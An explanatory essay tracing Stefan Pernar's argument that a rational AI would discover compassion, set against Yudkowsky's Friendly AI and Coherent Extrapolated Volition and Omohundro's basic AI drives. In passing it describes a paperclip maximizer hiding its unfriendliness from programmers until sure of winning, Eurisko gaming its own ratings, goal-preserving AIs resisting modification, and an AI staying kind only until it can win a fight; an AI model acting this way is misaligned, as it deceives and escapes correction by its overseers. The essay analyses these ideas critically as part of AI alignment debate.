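# Stefan Pernar's critique of Friendly AI and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

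## 2001 to 2004: Friendly AI and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Stefan Pernar, author of the book *Jame5*, is a critic of Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's programme to design a powerful AI that would be good for humanity and remain so as it improved itself. Pernar argued that goodness follows from natural selection and that a sufficiently rational AI would discover it without help, leaving the designers of a Friendly AI with nothing to do. He argued this on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists, on his blogs and on LessWrong, a rationality forum where Yudkowsky was a leading writer. In *Benevolence*, an early paper he attached to a message on the AGI list, he gave his job as director of the corporate security office at Siemens in China and his address as Beijing. At that stage he still wrote a goal for the AI, and he meant it to honour Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal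 that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. By 2009 he claimed that unfriendly AI would not be a problem, and by 2015 that the problem of Friendly AI was either pointless or hopeless.

The dispute is about where an AI's goals come from. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and an agent tries to get the highest score it can. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, gave the example of a mind that rates an action at 23.75 and its omission at 8.94, and so takes the action. The arithmetic doesn't determine what deserves a high score. The paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, illustrates the danger. In a statement printed by Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky said it would take a person apart for the atoms without any hatred. Until it was nearly certain of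 winning, it would also try to persuade its programmers that it was friendly.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. A moral realist can hold that slavery was wrong even in a society where everybody approved of it. But even if moral realism is true, the paperclip maximizer might know the moral truth and go on making paperclips. Pernar therefore also needs to claim that a rational enough mind would act on the moral truth it knew.

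### Why Yudkowsky thought benevolence needed a designer

In 2001 Yudkowsky divided the work of building a Friendly AI into content, acquisition and structure. Content means getting a particular decision right, acquisition means building an AI that can learn what is friendly, and structure means building an AI that *wants* to learn it. He thought only structure had no counterpart elsewhere in AI research. Great intelligence would help an AI learn what is friendly, but only "if the AI wants to acquire Friendliness", and intelligence does not supply that wish.

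He argued that people miss this because they judge an artificial mind by their own. Humans argue about moral conclusions and overlook the mental machinery they all share and use in arguing. When an audience hears about an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to solve a mathematical problem, killing everyone in the process, all the listeners see at once that this is unfriendly, but they are using their own mental machinery to judge it. An AI could make the same judgment only if somebody had built equivalent machinery into it, and it would care about the judgment only if somebody had built that concern in too.

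Yudkowsky later put the point in numerical form in the essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. A statement about every mind that a trillion bits or fewer can specify has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This argument is related to the later orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The argument is not conclusive, since the *rational* minds might be a small and uniform subset of all possible minds, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects every mind to reach the same morality.

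The 2001 work also rests on assumptions about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky planned conservatively, like a bridge engineer who allows for ten times the expected traffic. He assumed that an AI would rise to superintelligence in weeks or hours and have its own advanced nanotechnology, making it so powerful that it would not need to bargain with anyone. He thought an extremely fast rise was the most likely course as well as the safest one to plan for. Someone who expects many AIs to rise slowly and to depend on each other and on people has less reason to rely entirely on the design of a single mind. But Yudkowsky thought that populations of interacting, evolving AIs would make Friendliness substantially harder to achieve, and in 2004 he listed directed evolution among the easier ways to wipe out the human species. Pernar later looked for goodness in evolution of this kind.

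### From a request to a volition

In 2001, Yudkowsky used a fairly simple model of friendliness, in which the AI should prevent involuntary pain, death and alteration, and try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) shows why requests are a poor guide, using the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request but not help him. Fred's volition, as Yudkowsky used the term, is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

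Besides adding knowledge, the AI has to work out what Fred would conclude if he thought faster and better, and what he would want if he were more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan in horror, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The AI must also model how people would influence one another as they matured, because nobody forms values alone.

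In principle, the procedure estimates what each person would believe if they had the knowledge they lack, thought for a year, and had fifty years to grow up. Yudkowsky wanted the question to have a factual answer, which an AI could estimate as it estimates anything else. He had no method for doing this and did not claim to have one. The paper describes what he wanted but not how to build it.

He did name three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

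- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction: the person will reject the banana if it comes and complain if it does not.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree, and at long distance they would find their own volition incomprehensible.

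### How the procedure handles disagreement

An AI that acts for everyone has to combine billions of volitions. To do this, Yudkowsky looked for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people that is not offset by strong disagreement. Unlike a majority vote, coherence takes into account how strong and clear preferences are, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

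*Creating Friendly AI* describes an imaginary planet that illustrates extrapolation well, though Yudkowsky invented it for another purpose. Its inhabitants are violently divided between Dexters, who want everyone to drive on the right, and Sinisters, who want everyone to drive on the left. If 60 of every 100 are Dexters, a vote today would put traffic on the right and leave the other 40 furious. The AI instead examines the reasons behind the votes and finds that both parties want fewer road deaths and disagree only about which side is safer. Suppose that accident figures, which nobody has yet collected, favour the left. When the AI adds that knowledge to its model of each inhabitant, 55 of the 60 Dexters change their minds. The other five keep a sentimental attachment to the right but admit it is not worth a life, so their opposition is muddled and counts for little. The extrapolated inhabitants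 now strongly agree on the left, which would have lost the vote. The AI reaches this result without any programmer telling it to prefer the left, or even that road deaths are bad.

If the accident figures had been impossible to predict, the volitions would have shown spread, and the AI should have left the question for the inhabitants to decide. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold back more readily than it acted. For example, if people's unimaginably distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, that is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, though it may be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle grow too large, a young Friendly AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess.

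Coherent Extrapolated Volition does not force people to agree. If it finds that humanity wants nothing coherent, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky hoped for a better result. He argued that many quarrels depend on errors of fact or reasoning, which extrapolation would remove, and that hatreds tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He knew this argument was weak where people do not share an aim to begin with. If 80% of humanity remained selfish after any amount of reflection, he conceded, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. His only protection against this was a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI, but could not steer it.

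### Why it is only an initial dynamic

Yudkowsky used "dynamic" to mean the process that computes a volition, and he called CEV an *initial* dynamic because he expected it to replace itself. Its first large task would be to determine what code humanity would want to run. The answer might be an improved way of extrapolating volitions, a different kind of AI, a legislative procedure, a constitution or an orderly shutdown. The programmers therefore need to get only enough right at the first attempt for CEV to determine this sensibly, since a bad enough starting procedure would also produce a bad successor.

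This explains two otherwise odd choices. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the system, although he guessed that its successor would contain one, because he thought that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He also declined to start by giving each individual a separate wish. A collective procedure can give power to individuals, but a purely individual one cannot revise the rules for how individuals interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

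Before finishing "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky decided that its rules about how much agreement an action requires, including the preference for "no" over "yes", might make the first system too hard to replace. He began treating them instead as features of a world that people might later choose to live in, but left the earlier passages in the paper. He also warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

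### Value-loading and objective morality

Value-loading means putting goals or values into an AI by design instead of expecting it to find them. Yudkowsky argued at length against writing down the correct values and installing them, so the complaint is mistaken if it attributes that plan to him. He argued that human psychology has hundreds of drives and that a list of ten commandments would at best capture rough copies of ten of them. The resulting AI, in his view, would protect people from harm but sacrifice their liberty, or whatever else the list left out. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) repeated with some exasperation that the builders of a Friendly AI do not impress their personal values on it.

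The complaint has more force against the procedure that CEV gives the AI, which ties it to humanity. In the discussion under that post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that "even very meta loves are loves". He argued that wanting an AI to follow a process for weighing everybody's wishes is still wanting something, and other people may not be grateful for it. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on a par with someone who takes the whole pie, even if both are doing what they want. This answers the charge of selfishness but not the rest of Hanson's point, which Yudkowsky had admitted in 2004 when he wrote that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". The programmers choose whose minds to extrapolate (the humans now alive, who may later vote to admit chimpanzees), what counts as thinking better, and that the AI should act on the result.

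Yudkowsky also allowed for an objective morality. If there is a "chain of moral logic so self-evident" that any open-minded human must follow it, then extrapolated humans would follow it too, and the AI would adopt it in the next round. He thought it quite unlikely that any grand unifying theory of morality existed. But a moral realist gives up little by accepting CEV if people would come to accept the moral truth.

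Yudkowsky and Pernar disagreed about whether an AI could find a morality that is correct regardless of what humans would conclude. When a correspondent worried that a majority might override an inalienable right, Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have to learn of the right from the people who perceived it, since "it isn't recorded anywhere else an FAI can find it". Pernar thought that an AI could learn morality from what natural selection had left alive, without consulting anyone. Yudkowsky had once held a similar hope. He wrote that at sixteen he had made a "huge philosophical blunder" about how morality worked, and had supposed that making a Friendly AI required only building a powerful self-improving system and sending it on its way. He did not admit that there was a problem to solve until he was twenty.

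## 2007: Pernar derives a goal for AI from natural selection

When he wrote *Benevolence*, Pernar did not yet expect a self-improving AI to become good by itself. He thought that an AI with a carelessly worded goal might convert the solar system into computers, and he spends much of the paper looking for better wording. The paper is undated. It cites a book from 2006, so 2007 is a plausible but uncertain date.

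Everyone wants a better life, but Pernar thought that no arrangement of the world people share could match everybody's idea of one. People have fought many wars over how to live and how to divide resources, and he feared that they would use powerful AIs to intensify these conflicts. To prevent this, he wanted to give AI a benevolent supergoal, the goal from which its other goals derive. That required a definition of goodness that did not belong to any one side, and he derived his from natural selection.

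### Good is what is left

Pernar's first example is the pleasure of eating, which he attributed to natural selection rather than to the tongue detecting some goodness in food. Ancestors who enjoyed overeating whenever they had the chance were more likely to survive the winter after a bad harvest. Those who did not enjoy it tended to die without descendants, so the enjoyment spread. Pernar explained morality the same way, arguing that what people call good is "what is left" after natural selection has removed the alternatives. He used "fitness" to mean the capacity of a being or a belief to survive that process.

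To get from appetite to morality he relied on Valentin Turchin, whose book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) describes the evolution of the mind as a series of metasystem transitions. In a metasystem transition, separate components come under the control of a new system, and the whole begins to act as a unit. Single cells went through one when they formed multicellular organisms. In the evolution of cognition, each new level controls the level below it. Pernar kept the lower levels of Turchin's list and changed the upper ones:

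| Level | Turchin | Pernar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Movement | Movement |
| 1 | Simple reflex | Simple reflex |
| 2 | Complex reflex | Complex reflex |
| 3 | Associative learning | Associative learning |
| 4 | Human thinking | Imagination |
| 5 | Culture | Human thinking |
| 6 | | Beliefs |
| 7 | | Charisma and science |

Associative learning lets an animal acquire a new reflex during its lifetime, whereas its ancestors could gain one only through a chance mutation. Pernar thought the step from associative learning to human thought was implausibly large. He put imagination between them because an animal that can imagine a situation can prepare for it before it arises, and he found support for this in Turchin's chapter on play. He replaced culture with beliefs because scientific knowledge, ideology, bias, faulty memory and misunderstanding also govern what a person thinks.

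A person born in another century or country would have held different beliefs, and from this Pernar inferred that people can believe practically anything. He argued that natural selection acts on beliefs as it does on bodies, so the moral convictions people hold today are the ones that have not yet died out. This argument requires only that beliefs vary, that people pass them on and that some beliefs help their holders survive, so it hardly depends on Turchin's levels.

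Pernar concluded that, except in a few narrow cases, nobody can tell which of the surviving beliefs are fit until selection has eliminated the unfit ones. He would not even rank humans above cockroaches, because a nuclear war that destroyed humanity would show that a large brain and opposable thumbs were a worse combination than a high tolerance for radiation.

This account may explain why people hold their moral beliefs, but it does not show that those beliefs are correct. Suppose one people exterminates another, believing it is entitled to. Its descendants keep that belief, and the victims' view dies with them. If good is whatever survives selection, there is no basis for calling the massacre wrong. Pernar could reply that selection is still under way and that murderous beliefs eventually destroy those who hold them. That may be true, but it is a prediction, and Pernar himself said that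 judgments about which belief is better are speculation until selection has settled them.

### Why "do good" goes wrong

If programmers give an AI the supergoal "do good" and the AI accepts Pernar's account of goodness, it will read the instruction as "increase fitness". Pernar thought the AI would have a further reason to increase its fitness, since an AI that neglected its own would eventually be replaced by one that did not. More computing power makes the AI fitter, so it will convert all the matter and energy it can reach into computronium, a hypothetical material that does nothing but compute.

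Adding the words "toward humanity" does not help. The AI would now try to increase humanity's fitness, and it might decide to prepare for a hostile AI from another civilisation. It would again turn the solar system into computronium, this time to build a defence.

Pernar treated these outcomes as things to prevent, which conflicts with his definition of goodness as fitness. By that definition, what the first AI did is good. He must have been judging it by another standard, presumably the welfare of the people now alive, which is sensible but which he did not derive from natural selection.

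His remedy was to tell the AI to treat individual humans "as if they were maximally fit". To explain what this would involve, he divided the history of the universe into four phases. The first runs from the Big Bang to the first chemical compound that copied itself. In the second, organisms adapted passively to their surroundings, and in the third, animals moved about and reacted to them. In the fourth, humans began to change their surroundings to suit themselves. Pernar's AI would extend this reshaping of the surroundings as far as possible.

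### From bliss to merger

According to Pernar, genes in the third phase came to carry an increasingly detailed model of the state in which an animal does best: well fed, safe and reproducing. An animal feels joy as it approaches this state and suffers as it moves away. Suffering is therefore an alarm for conditions that made it harder for some ancestor to pass on its genes. Memes, ideas that people pass on as they pass on genes, later added to the model. The model is only a best guess, because a child's existence proves that its parents were fit but not that the child is, since the child may face a different environment or carry a harmful mutation.

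An AI that treats people as maximally fit would read all of a person's genes and memes and build an environment that suits every one of them. Natural selection could no longer act on this person, who would always be at the centre of their own model of the best state and never learn of any shortcoming. Pernar expected this to produce permanent bliss.

Taken literally, the plan accommodates every idea a person holds, including the bad ones. CEV would leave out Fred's wish to kill Steve, but Pernar's AI would have to build Fred a world where his hatred benefits him.

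Pernar had a different reason for going further. People in permanent bliss cannot grow, and he argued that knowing this would cause them the one form of suffering the AI could not remove. The AI could give them the illusion of growing, but Pernar ruled this out as contrary to their CEV.

Since some suffering is unavoidable, he wanted people to benefit from it. He took the idea of growth from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had defined it as an increase in the complexity of patterns. Pernar objected that this definition does not specify which growth is desirable, and proposed that people should grow towards higher fitness. He described two ways for the AI to guide them. It could allow only as much hardship as stagnation would have caused, so that a person who would have suffered ten units of frustration suffers ten units of useful effort instead. Or it could allow any amount of hardship,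 say a thousand units, if the person receives at least as many units of reward.

At the end of either course, the AI would gradually bring back selection pressures. By then it would have spent far more effort on its own fitness than any human could, and would be the fittest entity anyone could know of. Anyone who wanted to become fitter would therefore want to merge with it. Pernar admitted that this does not sound appealing from a human perspective. He compared it with the Buddhist path to Nirvana, where suffering and the separate self end, and he proposed to make growth optional. The idea of optional growth also came from Goertzel (2004), who had written in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* of "Voluntary Joyous Growth" and of AI that respects volition.

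The merger depends on people wanting fitness, and there is little sign that they do. Yudkowsky wrote in *Fake Utility Functions* that "humans are trying to maximize fitness" is the exact opposite of what evolutionary psychology says. Selection left people with many separate desires, which they pursue for their own sake. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* gives the example of a parent, who would probably go on loving children who had given up their genomes altogether. Pernar's fitness covers beliefs as well as genes, so these points do not refute him outright. He was also right that many people would find permanent comfort stifling. But someone can practise the piano because she wants to play well, without caring whether she or her ideas outlast their rivals.

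### The supergoal and two hardships

Pernar defined suffering as a negative experience that matches a person's sense of moving away from what their genes and memes model as the best state. Joy is a positive experience that matches their sense of moving closer to it. Growth is an absolute increase in a person's fitness. He used these terms to write the supergoal, which was that the AI should keep involuntary human suffering as low as it can and direct any unavoidable suffering towards growth. When people suffer voluntarily and grow by it, the AI should give them at least as much joy in return.

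Under Pernar's supergoal, the AI should prevent a kidney stone or stop the pain, because nobody chooses to have one. If it can do neither, it should help the patient come out of the illness fitter, perhaps with better habits. A student who signs up for two years of exhausting night classes has chosen the exhaustion, so a different rule applies. The AI has to give her at least as much joy as the suffering the classes cause her, but only if they make her fitter.

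To settle her account, the AI has to know whether the classes made her fitter. It could in principle measure her suffering and joy by reading the model in her genes and memes. But Pernar held that only natural selection can determine her fitness, and the AI shields her from natural selection until the last stage of the plan.

The AI could estimate fitness, as a life insurer estimates how long its customers will live. But fitness depends on the environment, as the cockroach shows, and here the AI chooses the environment. In a world designed to suit her, the student is already as fit as she can be. To conclude that she has grown, the AI must estimate how she would fare in some other world, and Pernar did not specify which.

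The supergoal also does not mention death. An AI that killed everybody painlessly in their sleep would reduce involuntary suffering to zero. Pernar plainly wanted people to live and grow, but his wording does not require the AI to keep them alive.

### What remained of CEV

*Benevolence* is an attempt at value-loading. Pernar meant his goal to honour CEV, but his argument uses CEV only to stop the AI from tampering with a person's self. The rest of the plan depends on this ban, yet he left it out of the supergoal itself. He defines suffering and joy as subjective, so an AI that was free to edit minds could satisfy most of the supergoal by making people feel content.

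He also wrote of an individual's CEV, although Yudkowsky's procedure was collective. Pernar may well have been right that people would reject a false sense of growth if they thought about it carefully, but he assumed this answer, whereas Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work it out. Unlike CEV, Pernar's supergoal does not provide for its own replacement, so the AI would have no instruction to revise it if people's extrapolated wishes favoured comfort over fitness. Making growth optional would reduce the conflict only for people who decline to grow.

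In *Fake Utility Functions*, which does not mention Pernar, Yudkowsky objected to deriving an AI's values from a single principle. He partly blamed his own use of the word "supergoal", by which he had meant a parent goal from which other goals descend. Some readers had instead looked for one supreme goal that overrides everything. He argued that human values do not derive from one another. A mother, for example, does not love her daughter because she has worked out that it serves some further end. He also argued that if designers leave out a single value, such as liberty, the result could be worse than death even if they include all the others.

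Yudkowsky's example of a supposed master value was complexity. Its supporters told him that an AI that valued complexity would encourage mothers to love their daughters, because the relationship is so complex. He replied that such an AI would then look for something more complex. He also argued that people who recommend complexity because it protects a mother's love actually value the love. If they valued complexity above all, they would say that a mother's love matters only because it is complex.

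*Benevolence* partly passes this test. Pernar justified growth by saying that people suffer without it, as if suffering were the basic concern, but then justified suffering by saying that it helps people grow. He can partly answer the charge that he left values out, because his definitions of suffering and joy refer the AI to everything in a person's genes and memes, which would include a mother's love. His distinction between voluntary and involuntary suffering also gives people some say over their own lives. The objection applies mainly to his account of growth, in which fitness alone determines which hardships deserve a reward.

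The AI's own fitness creates a further difficulty. Pernar had argued that an AI that does not pursue fitness will lose its place to one that does, but his supergoal directs the AI to spend its resources on human joy and growth. A less generous rival could therefore overtake it. If the AI had no rivals, it could be generous without that risk, but it would also not face the competition that led Pernar to expect it to become so fit.

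## 2009: Pernar argues that a rational AI would correct its own goals

In *Benevolence*, Pernar worried about the wording of an AI's supergoal. By November 2009, when he defended his ideas in a long discussion on LessWrong, he thought the wording hardly mattered. He argued that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to notice that a heartless goal was mistaken, and would reinterpret it. When a commenter asked whether he meant that unfriendly AI is not a problem, Pernar quibbled with the details but confirmed that "it will not be a problem".

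The argument came from a short post on his blog and has three steps:

1. Compassion is a universal value, in the sense that any sufficiently rational mind will recognise it as one.
2. AIs have a basic drive to avoid counterfeit utility, a high score obtained by corrupting the measure instead of achieving the goal.
3. An AI that has improved itself beyond human ability will therefore dismiss any utility function that conflicts with compassion as counterfeit.

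A shipping company might tell such an AI to maximise profit when the most profitable plan would starve the crews. On Pernar's account, the AI would doubt that whoever wrote the instruction was of sound mind, and would interpret it more kindly. The company would not have to specify kindness beforehand, and CEV's extrapolation of humanity's wishes would be unnecessary.

### From existence to co-existence

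Pernar told the other commenters that he had worked on *Jame5* for two years before the insight that led him to call compassion a condition of existence. He summarized his reasoning for them, starting from the preference for existing over not existing. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims, or personal rules, that they could want everyone to follow. Pernar thought that the preference for one's own existence passes this test only if it expands to include the existence of others. In his account, the utility function then becomes "ensure continued co-existence", and compassion follows as a subgoal.

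He also called a utility function irrational if following it would eventually leave the agent unable to gain more utility, as happens when the agent dies. He thought "ensure continued co-existence" was the only utility function that did not end in the agent's destruction.

The Kantian step is weak. Suppose two shipwrecked sailors find a plank that will carry only one of them. Each can accept that everyone should follow the rule "save yourself", and they will still fight over the plank. They would share a rule of saving each other only if each already cared about the other's life, which is the compassion Pernar was trying to derive. A paperclip maximizer would easily pass Kant's test, since its goal would be served if everyone made paperclips.

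A commenter whom Pernar addressed only as Robin also doubted the starting point, objecting that a paperclip maximizer would rather turn its own parts into paperclips than go on existing. Someone answered that any being with a goal needs to exist at least long enough to achieve it. That is true, but it makes existence only a means to the goal. The maximizer would protect itself while there was still metal to collect, then melt itself down at the end. Pernar allowed that his morality had little to offer an agent with no wish to exist or to be rational, and added that nobody needs advice on how to achieve non-existence. But the maximizer would still be reasoning perfectly well when it chose to destroy itself.

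Tim Tyler, who agreed with Pernar that morality has some objective basis, disputed the claim that these values were "unobjectionable". He pointed out that an agent that wants every atom in the universe for itself objects to the existence of other agents. Pernar replied that by unobjectionable values he meant values that do not eventually lead to their holder's extinction, which is different from values nobody could object to. Tyler also found "ensure continued co-existence" vague, and asked Pernar to apply it to trolley problems, the dilemmas in which saving several people means killing one. The request was fair, because an AI that kept a hundred people in a reserve and took the rest of the planet would still be co-existing with humanity.

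### Who counts as sufficiently rational

A commenter, Adelene, objected that compassion is not universal even among humans, let alone among all possible minds. Pernar replied that she had misunderstood him. He claimed that rational minds would *recognise* compassion as a value, and that people who lack it are less rational. He gave antisocial personality disorder as an example, stressing the word "disorder". He compared it to blindness, arguing that sight is an enormous advantage even though some people are born blind.

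The comparison works only if compassion is as useful as sight. Another commenter doubted this and suggested that a lack of compassion might have helped a Stone Age man fight other tribes and rise within his own. The commenter also recalled that Thrasymachus, the cynic in Plato's *Republic*, asked how a just man can do better than an unjust one who can act justly whenever it benefits him. Similarly, a ruthless AI could act kindly for as long as that helped it.

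This commenter also complained that people could defend any creed with the words "sufficiently rational". A Muslim psychiatrist could diagnose "Unbeliever Disorder" and say that anyone who rejects Islam is not yet rational enough. When accused of merely asserting things, Pernar generally replied that he had laid out the evidence in more than twenty blog posts, which people were rejecting without reading. He was right that an independent argument would make a difference. If he could show that a mind without compassion must make some identifiable mistake, he would not be defining his opponents as irrational. His derivation of co-existence was meant to identify such a mistake but doesn't.

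Pernar did offer some historical evidence, saying that compassion had become a central doctrine of all the major spiritual traditions although Zoroaster, Buddha, Lao Zi and Jesus lived far apart. A commenter, CronDAS, replied that compassion had evolved only once, in mammals, and asked for an example from an intelligent non-mammalian species. Pernar protested that nobody could meet that demand, because humans are the only species with human-level reason. He had a point, but the lack of other examples weakens his own claim about all rational minds at least as much. Robin suggested that he would do better to cite dogs, wolves and some birds, which seem to have evolved something like morality separately. But Robin added that an AI might not face the pressures that produced it in social animals.

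Robin's main objection drew on David Hume's argument that a statement about what *is* the case cannot by itself establish what anyone *ought* to do. All rational minds might therefore accept Pernar's proof without changing their goals. Pernar answered that two "very basic acts of will", the desire to exist and the desire to be rational, are enough to overcome this objection.

This reply works, but it turns the moral claim into advice that anyone who reasons well and wants to survive should be compassionate. For a powerful AI, that advice is good only if compassion helps it survive.

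### When cooperation pays

Pernar quoted Charles Darwin's remark that a tribe whose members were always ready to help each other would defeat other tribes. Darwin's example explains why members of one tribe help one another, but the other tribes in it are defeated.

Kaj Sotala, another participant in these debates, had argued on a LiveJournal blog that Pernar's reasoning is valid only in a soft takeoff, a slow rise of many interacting AIs. In a hard takeoff, where one or a few AIs quickly gain control, the pressure to cooperate never arises and "we simply get a paperclip maximizer". A LessWrong commenter mistook these words for Pernar's and thought they explained the confusion about his claim. Pernar corrected the mistake and credited Sotala. Robin thought the limitation made Pernar's result somewhat less relevant.

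A toy calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates why the balance of power matters. Two parties hold 100 units of resources between them. If they cooperate, each gains a fifth of what the weaker party holds, because a party with little can offer little in trade. If they fight, they destroy two fifths of what the weaker party holds, and the winner takes everything left. The stronger party, or either party if they are equal, can expect these results:

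| Holdings | Chance of winning a fight | Result of cooperating | Expected result of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 against 50 | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 99 against 1 | 99% | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| 99 against 1 | 99.9% | 99.2 | 99.5 |

Between equals, a fight destroys 20 units and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each can expect 40, much less than it would get by cooperating. A party that holds 99 units gains only 0.2 from cooperating, and it will fight if it is confident enough of victory. At a 99% chance of winning it still does not fight, because it has so much to lose. Shulman (2010) similarly argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI which could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity has less motive for conflict, and that its choice depends on whether cooperation or conflict has the higher expected utility. But the AI in the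 middle row holds back only out of caution and would attack as soon as its chances improved.

A soft takeoff therefore doesn't settle the matter in Pernar's favour. One commenter pointed out that a community of AIs might become altruistic towards each other but never develop compassion for humans, if humans were never serious competitors. The first row would then describe how the AIs relate to one another, and the third row how they relate to people.

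CronDAS went further and asked why anybody should care what evolution favours, when people could in principle form a singleton, a single power without rivals, and end evolution. Runaway nanobots that destroyed all life on Earth would be fitter than the life they replaced, and CronDAS could not see what that had to do with goodness. Pernar called this the typical reply of a follower of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He said that CronDAS already cared, like everyone who enjoys food and stays out of the way of trains, because people whose ancestors had ignored the conditions of their existence would not be here.

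Another commenter, Wedrifid, was glad to exist but felt no loyalty to evolution for it. He expected to be no match for a superintelligence, however well he adapted, and thought his only plausible chance of survival was a system that dominated all competition and was programmed to let him live. "Evolution created us," he wrote. "But it'll also kill us unless we kill it first." When Pernar insisted that evolution is a force of nature, Wedrifid answered that gravity is one too, and that it was time to reach escape velocity. Pernar instead compared resisting evolution to hovering a space shuttle at ten kilometres until the fuel runs out.

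The shuttle would be a good comparison if a singleton had to keep using resources to hold off competitors. A singleton without competitors still has to survive asteroids and its own mistakes, but compassion does not help it survive those dangers.

### What Omohundro meant by counterfeit utility

Pernar took his second premise from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and considered it fairly uncontroversial. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He claimed that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their measurements of utility from corruption.

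Forged money is the simplest example of counterfeit utility. Yampolskiy explains in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that money is meant to measure the value of goods and services, and a forger obtains it without producing either. Something similar happened in Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s, which rated its own rules by how often they contributed to a good result. One rule did nothing but find highly rated rules and add its own name to the list of rules that had proposed them, which soon gave it a very high rating.

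Omohundro expected a more advanced AI to avoid this. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he imagines a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it wins, tracked by a counter in its memory. The machine could raise the counter directly. Before changing itself, however, it predicts that the changed machine would keep raising the counter without winning any more games. That outcome is bad by its current goal, so it works to prevent the change. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, added that if the designers define the goal as making the counter as large as possible, the machine has no reason to play chess.

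The machine in this example compares its score with its own goal. Raising the counter is counterfeit because the machine was supposed to win games and hasn't won any. For a paperclip maximizer, counterfeit utility would be a large number in memory with no paperclips to match. A paperclip made from the steel frame of a hospital is genuine because it counts toward the maximizer's goal. Pernar used the term for a goal that conflicts with an outside standard, which is a different idea, and Omohundro's argument doesn't support it.

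Pernar cited Omohundro to show that designers could leave an AI's goals alone, but Omohundro advised the opposite. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote that the chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. A paperclip maximizer would resist compassion for the same reason, since compassion would use up time and metal. Omohundro concluded that the drives would probably have quite negative effects unless designers included prosocial terms in the utility function. Without those terms, his chess robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

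Robin told Pernar that he had misread Omohundro. Borrowing a comparison from Sotala, Robin said that humans know their values differ from what evolution promotes and aren't bothered by it. Robin thought that only self-contradiction could compel an agent to change its utility function. Pernar asked whether ignoring compassion would be self-contradictory if our existence depended on it. Ignoring it might be very foolish for a being that wants to exist. But such a being would have reason to be kind only as long as kindness kept it alive, and its final goal could stay the same.

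Omohundro did describe situations in which an AI would accept new goals. A system that had become very poor might take payment to promote a marketer's products. A criminal system might agree to include law-abiding terms in its utility function to avoid imprisonment. These cases are the best support for Pernar in Omohundro's work, since the AI ends up with better values than its designers gave it. But they also require somebody strong enough to imprison the AI, so the argument again depends on the balance of power.

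Other writers have doubted how firmly Omohundro established the drives. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the arguments compelling but primarily philosophical. *AI prediction case study 5* adds that humans, who are not expected utility maximisers, do not fit the prediction well. Yampolskiy calculated that an AI that judged changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy would still get one in a hundred wrong, and a fast machine makes many decisions. If these doubts are justified, an AI's goals might change. That would not do much to support Pernar's argument, because a mistake could change the goals in any direction, and Yampolskiy specifically feared an AI switching to goals that are easier to achieve.

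Pernar's conclusion would follow for an AI whose designers gave it the goal of doing whatever is truly good, along with a list of instructions that was only a first guess at what that is. If this AI discovered that compassion is truly good, it would have reason to correct the list. But its designers would first have had to make it care about what is truly good, which is a form of value-loading. Yudkowsky had called this part of the work "structure" in 2001.

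### Yudkowsky's answer and Tyler's middle position

Yudkowsky had already answered arguments of this kind in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). He warned against expecting any AI to discover a "One Great Moral Principle We Don't Even Need To Program". He named Marc Geddes and the novelist John C. Wright as examples of people who expect this, but did not mention Pernar.

Besides the calculation about a trillion bits, the essay has an argument from physics. Suppose a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. No law of nature prevents an engineer from building an almost identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out from under the transistor at that moment and sets its output to −3 volts. This second mind would reject the argument. Yudkowsky thought that people who expect every AI to see reason are imagining a ghost inside the machine that reads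 the code and hands it back if it is unreasonable. In his view "the code is the AI", so there is no ghost to review it.

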